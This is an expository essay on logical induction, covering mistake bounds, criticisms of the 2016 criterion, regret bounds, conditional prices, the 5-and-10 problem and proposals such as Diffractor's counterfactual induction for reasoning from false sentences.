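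This is consistent with f being uncomputable. A program can find t by searching for a proof of φ, but f has to return a number for every sentence, and the search never ends if φ is not a theorem.

The prices before day t are the ones a user wants, and for those LIA's bound does not say when the mistakes happen. Each copy in the trading firm has to cover its worst plausible loss. On day n the firm works out, for every plausible world W, how much money the copy would have left,

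b + W(T₁ + … + Tₙ₋₁),

and how much the new order Tₙ would lose. If the loss is larger than the money left in some plausible world, the firm scales the whole order down until the copy can afford it. If the trader's own orders have ever reached a loss of b dollars in a world that was plausible at the time, the copy stops trading for good.

A trader with a budget of $1 that buys a share for 60 cents therefore has only 40 cents to spend until D settles the sentence, even if the sentence is certain to be proved. Suppose D releases each theorem φₙ on day 10ⁿ. If the trader buys φ₆ on day 6 and waits for confirmation, it can buy again on day 1,000,000. It then buys φ₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, which D confirms on day 10¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The sentences between φ₆ and φ₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ may have been underpriced on their own days, but this trader earned nothing from them, so they do not count towards its limit. It could spread its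 dollar over more sentences, but each bet would be smaller and earn less.

The limit of 1,460 applies to the trader's completed bets. If every bet takes as long as these, the fourth purchase comes on a day whose number is 10 raised to the power 10^1,000,000, and the bound does not require the remaining mistakes to come any sooner.

### More work per day or more days

Garrabrant and colleagues expect a trade-off between a logical inductor's running time on day n and the number of days its prices take to converge, but they leave it to others to quantify. They do not specify LIA's running time either, because it also depends on how LIA orders traders and candidate prices.

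The number of days a logical inductor takes to learn something is, on its own, a poor measure of its speed. If a logical inductor is changed to post on day n the prices it would have posted on day 2ⁿ, and the deductive process is sped up in the same way, the result is still a logical inductor, because any efficient trader against the new prices could trade against the old ones on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The new inductor posts on day 20 the prices that the original posted on day 1,048,576, but it has to do all the work of those million days. An inductor that is slowed down, so that it posts its original day n prices only on day 2ⁿ, may stop being a logical inductor, because traders have exponentially more time to study the prices and some may find a way to exploit them.

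Most of LIA's daily computation goes into the market maker's search for prices. If the firm trades in 50 sentences and the market maker prices them to the nearest cent, there are 101⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁰, possible lists of prices. The market maker checks each list it tries against up to 2⁵⁰ ways of making the sentences true or false. One participant in the discussion of *some criticisms of the logical induction paper* doubts that any practical algorithm will look much like LIA, because finding balancing prices is very hard when the orders are merely continuous functions of the prices.

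A less exact search adds few mistakes. The argument works as long as the market maker's daily limits have a finite sum. If the limit on day n were 1/n² dollars instead of 2⁻ⁿ, the firm's total gain would stay below $1.65, and the bound on trader k would rise from 3·2ᵏ⁺ᵇ to 3.65·2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars, about a fifth more. On day 100 the search would have to be accurate to a hundredth of a cent, compared with about 8 × 10⁻³¹ dollars in the original. The running time saved depends on the orders placed, and there is no general formula for the tradeoff between running time and mistakes.

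### Is the criterion too weak?

*Some criticisms of the logical induction paper*, signed by Rob, blames the definition of exploitation for the missing rates. The definition considers only whether a trader can make an unlimited profit, not how quickly the reasoner fixes the flaw that the trader has found. LIA admits traders one at a time, so on any given day it has admitted only finitely many. A user who knows only that LIA will eventually hold off every trader therefore can't infer whether it holds off a particular trader today.

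Rob imagines a version of LIA that stops admitting traders after some number too large for anyone to reach. It would lose the criterion's guarantees, yet nobody would ever see a different price. He also compares Newton's method, which uses a function's slope to find where it crosses zero, with a method that tries every fraction in an arbitrary order. Both eventually get as close as one likes, so convergence alone is a poor reason to trust a method.

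Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on learning theory, replies in the same discussion that much of theoretical computer science is asymptotic, and that logical induction is best read as a proof that certain goals are achievable at all. She adds that no learner can recognise all patterns by the same date. If two models first disagree on day one million, no learner can tell them apart on day 1,000. The version of LIA that stops admitting traders would still prevent every trader it had admitted from exploiting it.

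Another participant shows that no single deadline can work for all traders. Six digits of π starting at some very distant position can take a million values, and a reasoner that cannot predict them will price each value at about a millionth of a dollar. Some trader with the right six digits written into its program can then multiply its money by a million. Such a trader exists for every later day, so there is no day after which all traders have stopped making large profits. At best, each trader can have its own limit, and LIA provides one.

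This answers the complaint that the theory contains no rates, but not Rob's point about the order of the traders. If LIA lists programs from the shortest up, a trader with a 20-bit program comes after more than a million others. Even with the better betting strategy, its limit is about 15 million mistakes. Kosoy suggests weighting each trader by 2 to the power of minus its program length, so that simple patterns count for more, as in Solomonoff induction. For the 20-bit trader with a budget of $1, that would reduce the limit to about 320 mistakes. The trader would still not join for a million days, unless the firm admitted all programs of up to n bits by day n, which would double the number of traders every day.

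Kosoy did not know whether two programming languages would lead to similar prices under this weighting. Rob accepted that such an ordering might work well, but he thought the success would then be due to the ordering and hardly at all to the criterion. The bounds suggest he is largely right, since the improvement from 15 million to 320 comes entirely from the weights, which the criterion does not specify.

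### Regret bounds and known deadlines

Kosoy agrees with Rob that ruling out unlimited profits is too weak a requirement by itself. By the standards of learning theory, one should also state how much a learner loses compared with a specified class of rivals. The usual measure is *regret*, the learner's total loss over T rounds minus the loss of the best rival in some fixed class. If regret grows more slowly than T, the learner's average loss per round approaches that of the best rival, and the formula for regret gives the rate.

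Kosoy had already adapted the market construction to forecasting in *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017). An incomplete model makes claims about some features of the data and leaves the rest open, for example by predicting every second bit of a sequence. In the discussion she states a bound for these forecasters. If gambler k has weight ξ(k), budget c has weight ζ(c), and the gambler's possible losses stay below b, then its gains are at most

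[Σ ξ(j)·ζ(c)·c] / [ξ(k)·(ζ(b+1) + ζ(b+2) + …)],

where the sum in the numerator runs over all gamblers j and budgets c. With LIA's weights this comes to 2·2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, close to the bound derived above. She expected that a bound on the total error of the forecasts would follow, with the weight of the correct model as one of its terms.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves finite-time bounds on the regret of an agent that chooses an action each round and then sees an outcome. Each of the agent's models assigns a set of probability distributions to every action, and an adversary may pick any distribution in the set. The agent forms its beliefs by running a prediction market among bettors. In one application, the agent plays T episodes of H steps each in an environment with S states and A actions, and its regret grows as H·√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors.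 Playing 100 times as many episodes therefore cuts the average regret per episode to about a tenth.

Logical induction lacks guarantees of this kind, which Appel and Kosoy obtain with a similar market. But their agent sees an outcome in every round, and they do not try to make their algorithm computationally efficient, whereas limited computing time is the central problem for a logical inductor. The post that announced the result, *paper infra bayesian decision estimation theory*, says that a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty would need metacognition, or reasoning about one's own reasoning.

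Late answers do limited harm in online learning if the learner knows how late they can be. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) describes a simple remedy for answers that arrive at most d rounds late. The learner rotates through d copies of its algorithm, so that each copy receives the answer from its last turn before its next one. If one copy's regret grows as T^(2/3), then d copies with T/d rounds each have a total regret of d × (T/d)^(2/3) = d^(1/3) × T^(2/3), so a delay of 1,000 rounds multiplies the regret by ten. *Safe Portfolio Learning from Untrusted Predictions* (2026) cites an older, general result by Weinberger and Ordentlich that a delay of d rounds multiplies regret by about √(d + 1).

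A known deadline would help LIA in the same way. Suppose D releases each theorem φₙ in a sequence at most d days after day n. A trader can then buy 1/d of a share whenever LIA makes the mistake of pricing φₙ at 90 cents or less on day n, and it will never have as much as $1 at stake. It can therefore bet on every such mistake, earning at least 0.1/d dollars each time. If it is trader number 100, LIA makes at most about 7.6 × 10³¹ × d of these mistakes from day 100 on. With a deadline of ten days, fewer than 1% of the prices up to day N are mistaken once N exceeds about 7.6 × 10³⁴, and a trader that reinvests its winnings lowers this threshold to a few million days. Unlike the theorems that follow from the criterion, this bound gives a definite day. But it covers only sentences that somebody will soon settle by calculation, and no fixed d exists for theorems with proofs of 10ⁿ characters.

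*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld 2023) extends the approach from beliefs to decisions, including repeated bets on digits of π, but it also gives no bound on how long learning takes. The theory requires an agent to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and to follow those that deliver the rewards they promise.

As of December 2026, no one seems to have published a finite-time learning guarantee for logical inductors over arithmetic. Levine (2026) still introduces logical induction by its 2016 criterion in *Math for AI safety*, a survey that invites mathematicians into the field. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove new limits on which probabilities for arithmetical sentences a program can compute or a formula of arithmetic can define, but they do not address how fast any reasoner approaches those probabilities.

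## Conditional probabilities and why they can go wrong

A mathematician often wants to know how likely one sentence, φ, would be if another, ψ, were true. A logical inductor prices only individual sentences, so this conditional probability has to be calculated from the prices of ψ and "φ and ψ". The result can be badly wrong even when both prices are nearly right.

### The definition and its cap

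In ordinary probability theory, the probability of φ given ψ is the probability of "φ and ψ" divided by the probability of ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues use the same ratio for prices, but never let it exceed 1:

Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ) if Pₙ(φ and ψ) < Pₙ(ψ), and 1 otherwise.

If ψ costs 40 cents and "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents, the conditional price of φ given ψ is 0.75.

Coherent probabilities need no cap, because "φ and ψ" can't be more probable than ψ. But a logical inductor may take a while to learn how "and" connects these particular sentences. In Garrabrant and colleagues' example, the inductor on day 17 gives "φ and ψ" a probability of 0.12 and ψ a probability of 0.01, so the ratio is 12, which the cap reduces to 1. A conditional probability of 1 may therefore mean that φ follows from ψ, or only that the inductor has not yet learned that "φ and ψ" implies ψ.

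The cap also covers the case where ψ has a price of 0 and the ratio is undefined. Every sentence, including both φ and not-φ, then has a price of 1 conditional on ψ. Garrabrant and colleagues call this choice nonstandard but convenient for their proofs, and they suggest justifying it by the principle of explosion, which says that anything follows from a contradiction. This case is common in LIA because on any day all but finitely many sentences have a price of 0.

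### What conditioning preserves

Despite these oddities, Garrabrant and colleagues prove a strong theorem, *closure under conditioning*. Replacing each day's prices in a logical inductor over Γ with the prices conditional on a fixed sentence ψ gives a logical inductor over Γ with ψ added as an axiom. The theorem also covers an efficiently computable list ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃, …, where the prices on day n are conditional on the first n sentences together.

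If the enlarged theory is consistent, everything proved about logical inductors applies to the conditional prices. They converge, are coherent in the limit, and come to reflect patterns among the enlarged theory's theorems before those theorems are proved individually. A user could start with an inductor that has no axioms of arithmetic, condition it on the axioms of Peano arithmetic, and obtain a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic.

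The proof uses a *conditional contract*, which a trader can assemble from ordinary shares. Let c be the ratio of the two prices, 0.75 in the example above. The trader buys one share of "φ and ψ" for 30 cents and sells 0.75 of a share of ψ for 40 cents a share, which brings in the same 30 cents. The contract costs nothing, and its value depends on the world:

| World | Value of the contract |
|---|---|
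| ψ true, φ true | 1 − 0.75 = +$0.25 |
| ψ true, φ false | −$0.75 |
| ψ false | $0 |

The conditional contract is the same as buying φ for 75 cents if ψ is true, and it is void if ψ is false. So if a trader could exploit the conditional prices, a second trader could copy its orders with conditional contracts and exploit the original prices, which no efficient trader can do. On days when the cap applies, the first trader would pay $1 for a share of φ. The second trader can skip that purchase because it can't make a profit.

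This argument needs the price of ψ to stay above some positive level, because c has that price in its denominator. If ψ is consistent with Γ, non-dogmatism guarantees that its price has a positive limit. The price can then be too low on only finitely many days, and closure under finite perturbations lets the proof ignore those days.

Garrabrant and colleagues need a stronger theorem for an infinite list of axioms. If an inductor treated the axioms as independent coin tosses, the first hundred together would have probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and the whole list would have probability 0. *Uniform non-dogmatism* rules this out. For any list of sentences that a program can enumerate and that is consistent with Γ, there is a single ε > 0 such that every sentence on the list has a limiting price of at least ε. Applying the theorem to the conjunctions of the first n axioms, for n = 1, 2, 3, …, shows that the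 limiting price of the condition stays at or above some fixed ε however many axioms the user adds.

### Provable and independent conditions

If Γ proves ψ, adding ψ as an axiom doesn't change what is provable. The probability of ψ tends to 1, and the conditional probability of φ given ψ tends to P∞(φ), the same limit as the unconditional probability of φ. The two probabilities of φ may differ widely until D confirms ψ.

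The theorem is most useful for independent sentences. Let ψ be "Peano arithmetic is consistent", which Peano arithmetic neither proves nor refutes. The limiting price of ψ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the conditional price of φ converges to P∞(φ and ψ)/P∞(ψ), an ordinary conditional probability. Gödel's example of an unprovable sentence follows from Peano arithmetic and ψ. Its ordinary price stays below 1, but its price conditional on ψ tends to 1, as it should. Sentences that record observations can also be independent of Γ, which is why conditioning matters for learning from sense data.

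Even here, the denominator can be small. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a sentence ψ that Γ does not refute has a limiting price of at least C·2^(−κ(ψ)), where κ(ψ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints ψ, and C is a positive constant, the same for all sentences. If κ(ψ) is 40, the guaranteed minimum is only about C × 10⁻¹². The conditional price still converges, but a user may have to wait until the inductor has priced both sentences to many decimal places.

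### Refutable conditions

Suppose ψ is "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7" and the digit is a 3. Γ refutes ψ, so adding ψ to Γ makes it inconsistent. The theorem still applies, so the prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor over the inconsistent theory, but so does every other computable sequence of prices.

This follows from the definition of exploitation. The deductive process for the enlarged theory contains ψ from the first day, along with everything D releases. By some day t, D has released enough to contradict ψ. From then on, no assignment of true and false makes ψ and all of D's released sentences true, so no plausible worlds remain.

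To exploit a market, a trader must make unbounded gains in plausible worlds, and after day t no plausible worlds remain. Before day t there are only finitely many days, and on each of them the trader's holdings can have only finitely many values because they involve finitely many sentences. The gains are therefore bounded, so no trader can exploit any prices. Over an inconsistent theory, a reasoner that prices every sentence at 37 cents forever meets the criterion, and so does one that alternates between 10 cents and 90 cents.

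The original prices must still meet the criterion over Γ, which is consistent, but this constrains the conditional prices very little. The prices of ψ and "φ and ψ" both converge to 0, so the ratio of their limits is 0/0. For any rational number c between 0 and 1, we can set the price of ψ to 0.5 and the price of "φ and ψ" to c/2 on every day before t. This makes only finitely many changes, so the result is still a logical inductor, and its conditional price for φ is c on each of those days.

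The price of an ordinary decidable sentence is equally unconstrained until D proves or refutes the sentence, but then it must approach 1 or 0, respectively. If a condition is refutable, a wrong price conditional on it never has to improve.

### Small prices and large swings

An inductor's conditional prices can go wrong even if nobody tampers with it, because small pricing errors have a large effect when the condition has a low price. Suppose ψ costs 0.001. If "φ and ψ" costs 0.0009, the conditional price of φ given ψ is 0.9, but if it costs 0.0001, the conditional price is 0.1. In general, an error of e in the price of the conjunction shifts the conditional price by e/Pₙ(ψ). To get the conditional price right to within 0.01 here, the inductor would have to price the conjunction to within 0.00001.

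The theorems about sequences don't guarantee this kind of accuracy, because they concern differences between prices and a conditional price is a ratio. For example, a logical inductor learns not to price a conjunction above its parts, in the sense that any excess of Pₙ(φₙ and ψₙ) over Pₙ(ψₙ) shrinks to 0. Prices of 2/n for the conjunction and 1/n for ψₙ are compatible with this, because the excess is 1/n, but their uncapped ratio is 200 percent every day.

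Provability induction can cause this problem even before D refutes the condition. The slow program from earlier only ever outputs 0, 1 or 2, so every sentence ψₙ, "on input n the output is 3", is refutable. The price of ψₙ on day n therefore tends to 0, although D may not refute ψₙ until long afterwards. For large n, a user who conditions on ψₙ on day n is already dividing by a number close to 0. The faster an inductor learns to recognise falsehoods, the sooner its conditional prices on them become unreliable.

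True conditions can also have tiny prices, which is another reason Garrabrant and colleagues do not judge calibration by prices conditional on how the earlier sentences came out. If the inductor cannot predict the sentences, the price of every possible list of outcomes tends to 0 as the list grows, and prices conditional on these lists need not be reasonable. For example, a list of 20 unpredictable digits of π should have a price of about 10⁻²⁰. If the list is correct, its price rises to 1 once D has determined the digits, and the conditional prices then become reasonable again.

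When a condition ψ is false, no trader has a lasting reason to correct a wrong conditional price. Suppose the price of φ given ψ is 0.1 and a trader has good grounds for thinking it should be 0.9. The trader can buy conditional contracts, but when D refutes ψ, they become void and it gets its money back. So does a trader that used such contracts to push the price down to 0.1. If the first trader instead buys shares of "φ and ψ" outright, it loses what it paid. In the rest of the theory, prices improve because traders who are wrong lose money to traders who are right, but no money changes hands when conditional contracts are voided.

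### The choice between 5 and 10 dollars

*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) sketches a logical inductor whose conditional beliefs stay wrong forever in this way. For each n, a program Aₙ prints either 5 or 10, as if choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Its score is Uₙ = Aₙ/10, which is 0.5 for printing 5 and 1 for printing 10.

The program uses the inductor's prices on day n to compute the expected score given Aₙ = 5 and the expected score given Aₙ = 10. Each of these conditional expectations is an average of the possible scores, weighted by their conditional prices. The program prints 5 if the first is larger and 10 otherwise. The correct values are 0.5 and 1, so with sensible conditional prices it would print 10.

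The construction has four premises:

- An algorithm like LIA sets the prices, except that one trader starts with most of the money. The criterion permits this, since it does not fix how much money each trader has.
- Every day this rich trader spends all its money on conditional contracts that hold the expected score near 0.5 given Aₙ = 5 and near 0 given Aₙ = 10.
- The other traders do not have enough money to move these expectations much.
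- D works out Aₙ and Uₙ in time for day n + 1. If D is slower, the rich trader can bet only on days that are far enough apart.

Since 0.5 is more than 0, the program prints 5. The rich trader's contracts on Aₙ = 5 were accurately priced, so it loses nothing on them. Its contracts on Aₙ = 10 were absurd, but they are void because the program did not print 10. The rich trader gets all its money back and does the same the next day. Poorer traders may have bet correctly that printing 10 would score 1, but their contracts are void too, so they never become rich enough to oppose the rich trader, and the output tends to 5.

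The false belief about printing 10 therefore prevents its own correction. It leads the program to print 5, which makes "Aₙ = 10" refutable, so D never releases anything that would make the rich trader lose money.

One commenter on the post suggested forcing the rich trader to lose its wealth by adding traders with enough money to keep the price of each option above some small ε. Sam Eisenstat replied that a higher price would not help, because the holder of a contract on Aₙ = 10 loses money only if the program actually prints 10 sometimes, whatever the market expects.

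Garrabrant considers changing the program so that it prints an option whenever the price of that option falls below ε. The contracts on Aₙ = 10 then sometimes come due, and the program learns to print 10 in all but a fraction ε of cases. He finds this unsatisfactory, partly because taking a bad option even occasionally could be disastrous. Another drawback is that printing 10 as an experiment may have different consequences from printing it by choice. The remedy isn't available for questions about mathematics, since nobody can set a digit of π to 7.

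Eisenstat pointed out a different repair for this example: make the inductor's prices obey propositional logic exactly and give probability 1 to everything already proved. "If Aₙ = 10 then Uₙ = 1" follows immediately from the definition of the score, so "Aₙ = 10 and Uₙ = 1" would have exactly the same price as "Aₙ = 10", and the conditional price of a score of 1 would be exactly 1. Nearly equal prices would not be enough, because both may be near 0, where a small difference can greatly change their ratio. But Eisenstat regards the example as mainly an illustration. The repair does not work in the cases of real interest, where the program cannot prove what each option leads to and has to generalise from experience.

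The premise about the rich trader is the most open to doubt. When the first commenter asked whether such a trader represents the basic difficulty, Eisenstat answered that the behaviour of logical inductors is hard to analyse precisely, so researchers often analyse something like a worst case instead. The construction is therefore evidence that the criterion allows a conditional belief to stay wrong forever, but it is no reason to expect this from LIA with an ordinary list of traders, where no single trader has to dominate.

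### Beliefs before a refutation

Human mathematicians often give good answers to *counterpossible questions*, which ask what would hold if a provably false sentence were true. Garrabrant and colleagues use Fermat's last theorem as their example. If you had asked a mathematician in 1993 what would follow if the theorem were false, they would have answered that some elliptic curves would not be modular, though number theorists expected all of them to be. After the theorem was proved in 1994, one could equally answer that 1 would equal 2, since anything follows from a contradiction, but the first answer seems much better.

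Garrabrant and colleagues see intuitive reasons to expect a logical inductor to give answers of the first kind. The inductor's beliefs have to allow for the worlds in which ψ is true until D rules those worlds out. They think those beliefs are likely to be reasonable if the refutation takes a long time.

For LIA, the bound on traders' gains supports part of this. Suppose that by day 100 D has released "if ψ then φ" but has not refuted ψ. In every plausible world, "φ and ψ" is then worth the same as ψ. If the conjunction costs gₙ dollars less than ψ on day n, a trader can buy the conjunction and sell ψ in equal numbers, making gₙ dollars on each pair without risk. Let it trade 4ⁿ·gₙ pairs, for a profit of 4ⁿ·gₙ² dollars. If this is trader number 100 with a budget of $1, its total gain must stay below 3·2¹⁰¹ dollars, so from day 100 on

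gₙ < √(3·2¹⁰¹) / 2ⁿ.

On day 100 this is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ dollars. So even if ψ costs only 0.001, the conditional price of φ given ψ is within about 2 × 10⁻¹² of 1.

The answer about elliptic curves is of this kind, because by 1993 mathematicians had proved that a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem would yield a non-modular curve. LIA's prices can reflect such links while ψ is unrefuted and its price is not very small. Once D has refuted ψ, "if ψ then φ" and "if ψ then not-φ" are true in every plausible world for every φ. The same kind of trader then pushes the prices of ψ and both conjunctions towards 0, and the bound no longer supports one ratio over another.

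The bound also covers only implications that D has already released. Users are more likely to ask about a φ whose connection to ψ nobody has yet proved or disproved, and for those questions the intuition is the only support. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee of reasonable answers. A refutable condition has probability 0 in the limit, and Garrabrant and colleagues write that they have not yet found anything satisfactory to say with confidence about a logical inductor's counterpossible beliefs.

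## Attempts to reason about what would follow from a false sentence

Mathematicians often reason from false sentences, for instance when they refute a conjecture by showing that something absurd would follow from it. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 demands on a good reasoner under logical uncertainty, and the sixteenth is to give reasonable answers to counterpossible questions, which are about what would follow if a logically false sentence were true. They prove that LIA meets the first twelve demands, but call the case of the sixteenth "interesting but unclear".

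In the example of Fermat's last theorem, once the theorem was proved, logic no longer gave a reason to prefer the answer that some elliptic curve would not be modular. Let ψ be "Fermat's last theorem is false" and χ be any sentence. If ψ is true, then so is "ψ or χ", and because ψ is provably false, it follows that χ is true. So ψ implies χ, whatever χ says, and "if ψ, then some elliptic curve is not modular" and "if ψ, then 1 = 2" are both theorems.

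Their proofs differ in length, though. Proving from ψ that a non-modular curve exists takes only the argument mathematicians already had in 1993. Proving from ψ that 1 = 2 also takes the proof that no such curve exists. Under an early conjecture about counterfactuals, χ is a counterfactual consequence of ψ when "if ψ then χ" has a short proof.

### Measuring a consequence by the length of its refutation

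*Counterfactual Induction*, an online post by the pseudonymous author Diffractor, builds a variant of logical induction on this conjecture. One motive is that conditional prices are weak when the condition's own price is near 0. Another is that people do not seem to reason by dividing probabilities. When asked how a lumber shortage in Estonia would affect the price of pencils, they imagine the shortage and then think about pencils. The post therefore assigns separate prices to beliefs held under an assumption, instead of calculating those prices by division.

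Let H be a finite set of assumptions, such as some axioms of arithmetic together with "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7", and suppose the digit is really a 3. Write ℓ(H) for the number of symbols in the shortest proof of a contradiction from H, and ℓ(H, φ) for the same number when φ is added to H. The post's first definition of the value of φ under H is

V(φ) = ℓ(H, φ) / ℓ(H).

"The digit is even" contradicts H almost immediately, because 7 is odd. If showing this takes 100 symbols and refuting H takes a billion, the value is 10⁻⁷. "The digit is odd" does not shorten the refutation of H, so its value is 1. These values stay the same after somebody computes the digit, because computing it does not change the shortest proofs.

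The Fermat case is similar. Suppose refuting "Fermat's last theorem is false" takes a million symbols: 100,000 to derive the existence of a non-modular elliptic curve and 900,000 to prove that no such curve exists. "Every elliptic curve is modular" has a value of 0.1 because adding it makes the 900,000 symbols unnecessary. The value of "1 = 2" is close to 0.

### The five properties

The first definition fails for sentences that have little to do with H. For example, either "digit number Ack(10, 10) of π is even" or its negation is false, but refuting the false one presumably takes far more than a billion symbols, so neither shortens the refutation of H. Both sentences therefore have a value of 1, and the two values sum to 2. The definition also gives ∞/∞ when no refutation exists.

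The post therefore keeps the ratio only as an upper limit on V(φ), and requires the values of φ and not-φ to sum to 1. The two limits must then sum to at least 1. To ensure this, the post counts proof lengths so that arguing by cases adds no extra length. If H with φ can be refuted in L symbols, and H with ψ in L′ symbols, then H with "φ or ψ" can be refuted in L + L′ symbols.

Long sentences cause another problem. Suppose φ and ψ are equivalent sentences too long for the limits to constrain. Their values might then be 0.2 and 0.7, so not-ψ would have a value of 0.3. If the market charges the same price for equivalent sentences, φ and not-ψ together sell for $1 but are worth only 50 cents, so a trader that sells both gains 50 cents. The post rules this out by requiring equivalent sentences to have equal values.

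That requirement creates a problem with the denominator. Suppose ψ is equivalent to not-φ given H, but only by a very long argument in propositional logic, and suppose refuting H takes 100 symbols with φ added, 200 with ψ added and 10,000 with neither. The limits are then 0.01 and 0.02, although the two values have to sum to 1. The post replaces the denominator with m(H), the smallest ℓ(H, τ) for any sentence τ that follows from H by propositional logic alone. One such sentence is "φ or ψ". Refuting H with it takes at most 300 symbols, so m(H) is no larger than that and the limits again sum to at least 1.

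The final definition allows any assignment of values between 0 and 1 with these properties:

- *Proof length:* V(φ) is at most ℓ(H, φ) / m(H).
- *Equivalence:* sentences that propositional logic shows to be equivalent given H have the same value.
- *Excluded middle:* V(φ) + V(not-φ) = 1.
- *Unitarity:* H itself, written as a single sentence, has value 1.
- *Subadditivity:* V(φ or ψ) is at most V(φ) + V(ψ).

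Such an assignment is a *valuation*, and it has the same role as a plausible world in ordinary logical induction. A share of φ under H is worth V(φ) dollars. If H is consistent, every sentence it proves has value 1 and every sentence it refutes has value 0, as desired.

One commenter objected that m(H) would always be tiny, because a refutable H implies a contradiction and τ could be that contradiction. The reply was that τ must follow from H by propositional logic alone, so τ cannot be a contradiction unless H is itself a propositional contradiction. The commenter then pointed out that the ratio is at least 1 for every such τ and can exceed 1. This is harmless in an upper limit, since values cannot exceed 1 anyway, but it would be a fault in a definition of the value.

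### Why the values are not probabilities

Suppose a long computation outputs a whole number, which is then divided by 4. Exactly one of the four possible remainders must occur. The post considers a valuation that gives 0.5 to every sentence naming one, two or three of the remainders. Excluded middle holds, because the negation of any such sentence names the other remainders and is also worth 0.5. Subadditivity holds too, because any two of these values sum to 1. But "remainder 0", "remainder 1" and "remainder 0 or 1" are each worth 0.5, whereas the probabilities of exclusive events add, so the third sentence would have to be worth 1.

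If the market's prices formed a probability distribution, one share in each of the four remainders would cost $1 in total. The shares are worth $2 in this valuation, so the buyer gains $1 and can repeat the trade every day. The buyer can't lose in any other valuation, because subadditivity keeps the four values from summing to less than 1. The buyer therefore exploits any such market, as long as proof lengths permit this valuation.

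The post's trader "buys" the four sentences that each name three remainders, but these purchases are bets against the sentences. The sequel, *counterfactual induction algorithm sketch fixpoint proof*, states explicitly that each bet pays the price minus the value. The four sentences' probabilities sum to 3 and their values to 2, so the trader gains $1, whereas an ordinary buyer would lose $1.

Raising each remainder to 50 cents would overcorrect. Excluded middle and subadditivity together limit the sum of the four values to 2, so a trader that sold all four shares for $2 would never lose money and would profit in any valuation where the sum is lower. While proof lengths allow the values to sum to either 1 or 2, the market has to keep the total price strictly between $1 and $2.

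### What the posts prove

*Counterfactual Induction* does not prove that a valuation always exists. It reports trouble showing that subadditivity is compatible with the other four properties, which could be satisfied together, and asks readers for counterexamples.

A simple formula closes this gap, given the post's way of counting proofs by cases. Let u(φ) be the lowest proof-length limit on φ or on any sentence that φ implies by propositional logic given H. Cap u(φ) at 1, and set it to 0 if propositional logic rules φ out. Now let

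V(φ) = the middle one of the three numbers u(φ), ½ and 1 − u(not-φ).

Exchanging φ and not-φ turns each of these numbers x into 1 − x, so excluded middle holds. Subadditivity takes three cases:

- If φ and ψ both have values of at least ½, the values sum to at least 1.
- If both values are below ½, they are u(φ) and u(ψ), and the rule for proofs by cases makes u(φ or ψ) at most their sum.
- If only the value of φ is below ½, the same rule gives u(not-ψ) ≤ u(φ) + u(neither φ nor ψ), from which the inequality follows.

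Where the limits impose no constraints, the formula assigns ½ to every sentence that H leaves undecided in propositional logic, the same valuation as in the remainders example.

The sequel turns the definition into an algorithm. A prover goes through all proofs in order of length, which gives provisional limits on V. For example, if it has found a 100-symbol refutation of H with φ and has checked that m(H) is at least 5,000, then V(φ) is at most 0.02. Traders can bet on sentences under any H, with budgets as in LIA. The algorithm finds a trader's worst case by minimising a linear function under finitely many linear constraints.

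The main theorem is that, for any continuous combined order from the traders, there are prices at which the order makes no gain in any valuation. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which extends Brouwer's to rules that assign a set of points to each point. Here the rule takes the current prices and returns all the prices at which the order they attract would do worst.

The proof needs a lemma because market prices respect implication: if φ implies ψ given H, then ψ's price is at least as high as φ's. The author thought that valuations might not, since a complicated sentence can be harder to refute than a simpler one that it implies. A third post, *counterfactual induction lemma 4*, shows that each valuation has a counterpart that respects implication and gives no sentence a higher value. A shorter argument shows that every valuation already respects implication. If φ implies ψ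 given H, then "ψ or not-φ" has value 1. Subadditivity gives V(ψ) + V(not-φ) ≥ 1, and so V(ψ) ≥ V(φ).

These results show that a market can price sentences under false assumptions without exploitable losses. The sequel defers questions about the properties of those prices, including whether they converge and how early they reflect a short proof that the prover has not yet found.

### Garrabrant's random theories

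Scott Garrabrant had earlier proposed a method that does not measure proofs at all. Proof lengths depend on the formal details of a proof system, and two systems that prove the same theorems can give very different lengths. Garrabrant's method adapts a random construction by Abram Demski, which draws sentences at random, favouring short ones, and keeps each sentence that is consistent with those already kept. To find out what would hold if φ were true:

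1. Start with a theory that contains only φ.
2. Draw a sentence at random, with a probability that halves for each extra bit of length.
3. Add the sentence if it is true of the natural numbers and consistent with the theory so far. Otherwise discard it, and in either case draw again, for ever.

The probability of ψ given φ is the chance that ψ follows from the finished theory. For any ψ, either ψ or not-ψ is true, and the procedure eventually draws the true one. It adds that sentence to the theory unless the two are contradictory, in which case the theory already proves the sentence's negation. The finished theory therefore settles every sentence, and the probabilities are coherent in the ordinary sense and assign φ probability 1. No program can test for truth, so Garrabrant suggests testing instead for consistency with Peano arithmetic, or with a complete theory drawn from a distribution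 that a program can approximate.

Garrabrant expected the method to agree with the idea about short proofs. If φ and ψ are complicated and a short proof leads from φ to ψ, the simple truths used in the proof will probably be added to the theory before ψ or not-ψ is considered, so that ψ follows. The same proof would not make φ likely given ψ. He called all this plausible but said that his intuitions might be very wrong.

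Supposing a false digit of π makes the method reject at least one axiom of basic arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic has seven short axioms about zero, successors, addition and multiplication, which are enough to carry out any finite calculation. If the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 3, these axioms refute "the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π is a 7". Since the finished theory is consistent and contains the false sentence, at least one of the seven axioms fails in every run, so the same axiom must fail in at least a seventh of them. A person asked to suppose that one remote digit is different would not conclude that addition might work differently.

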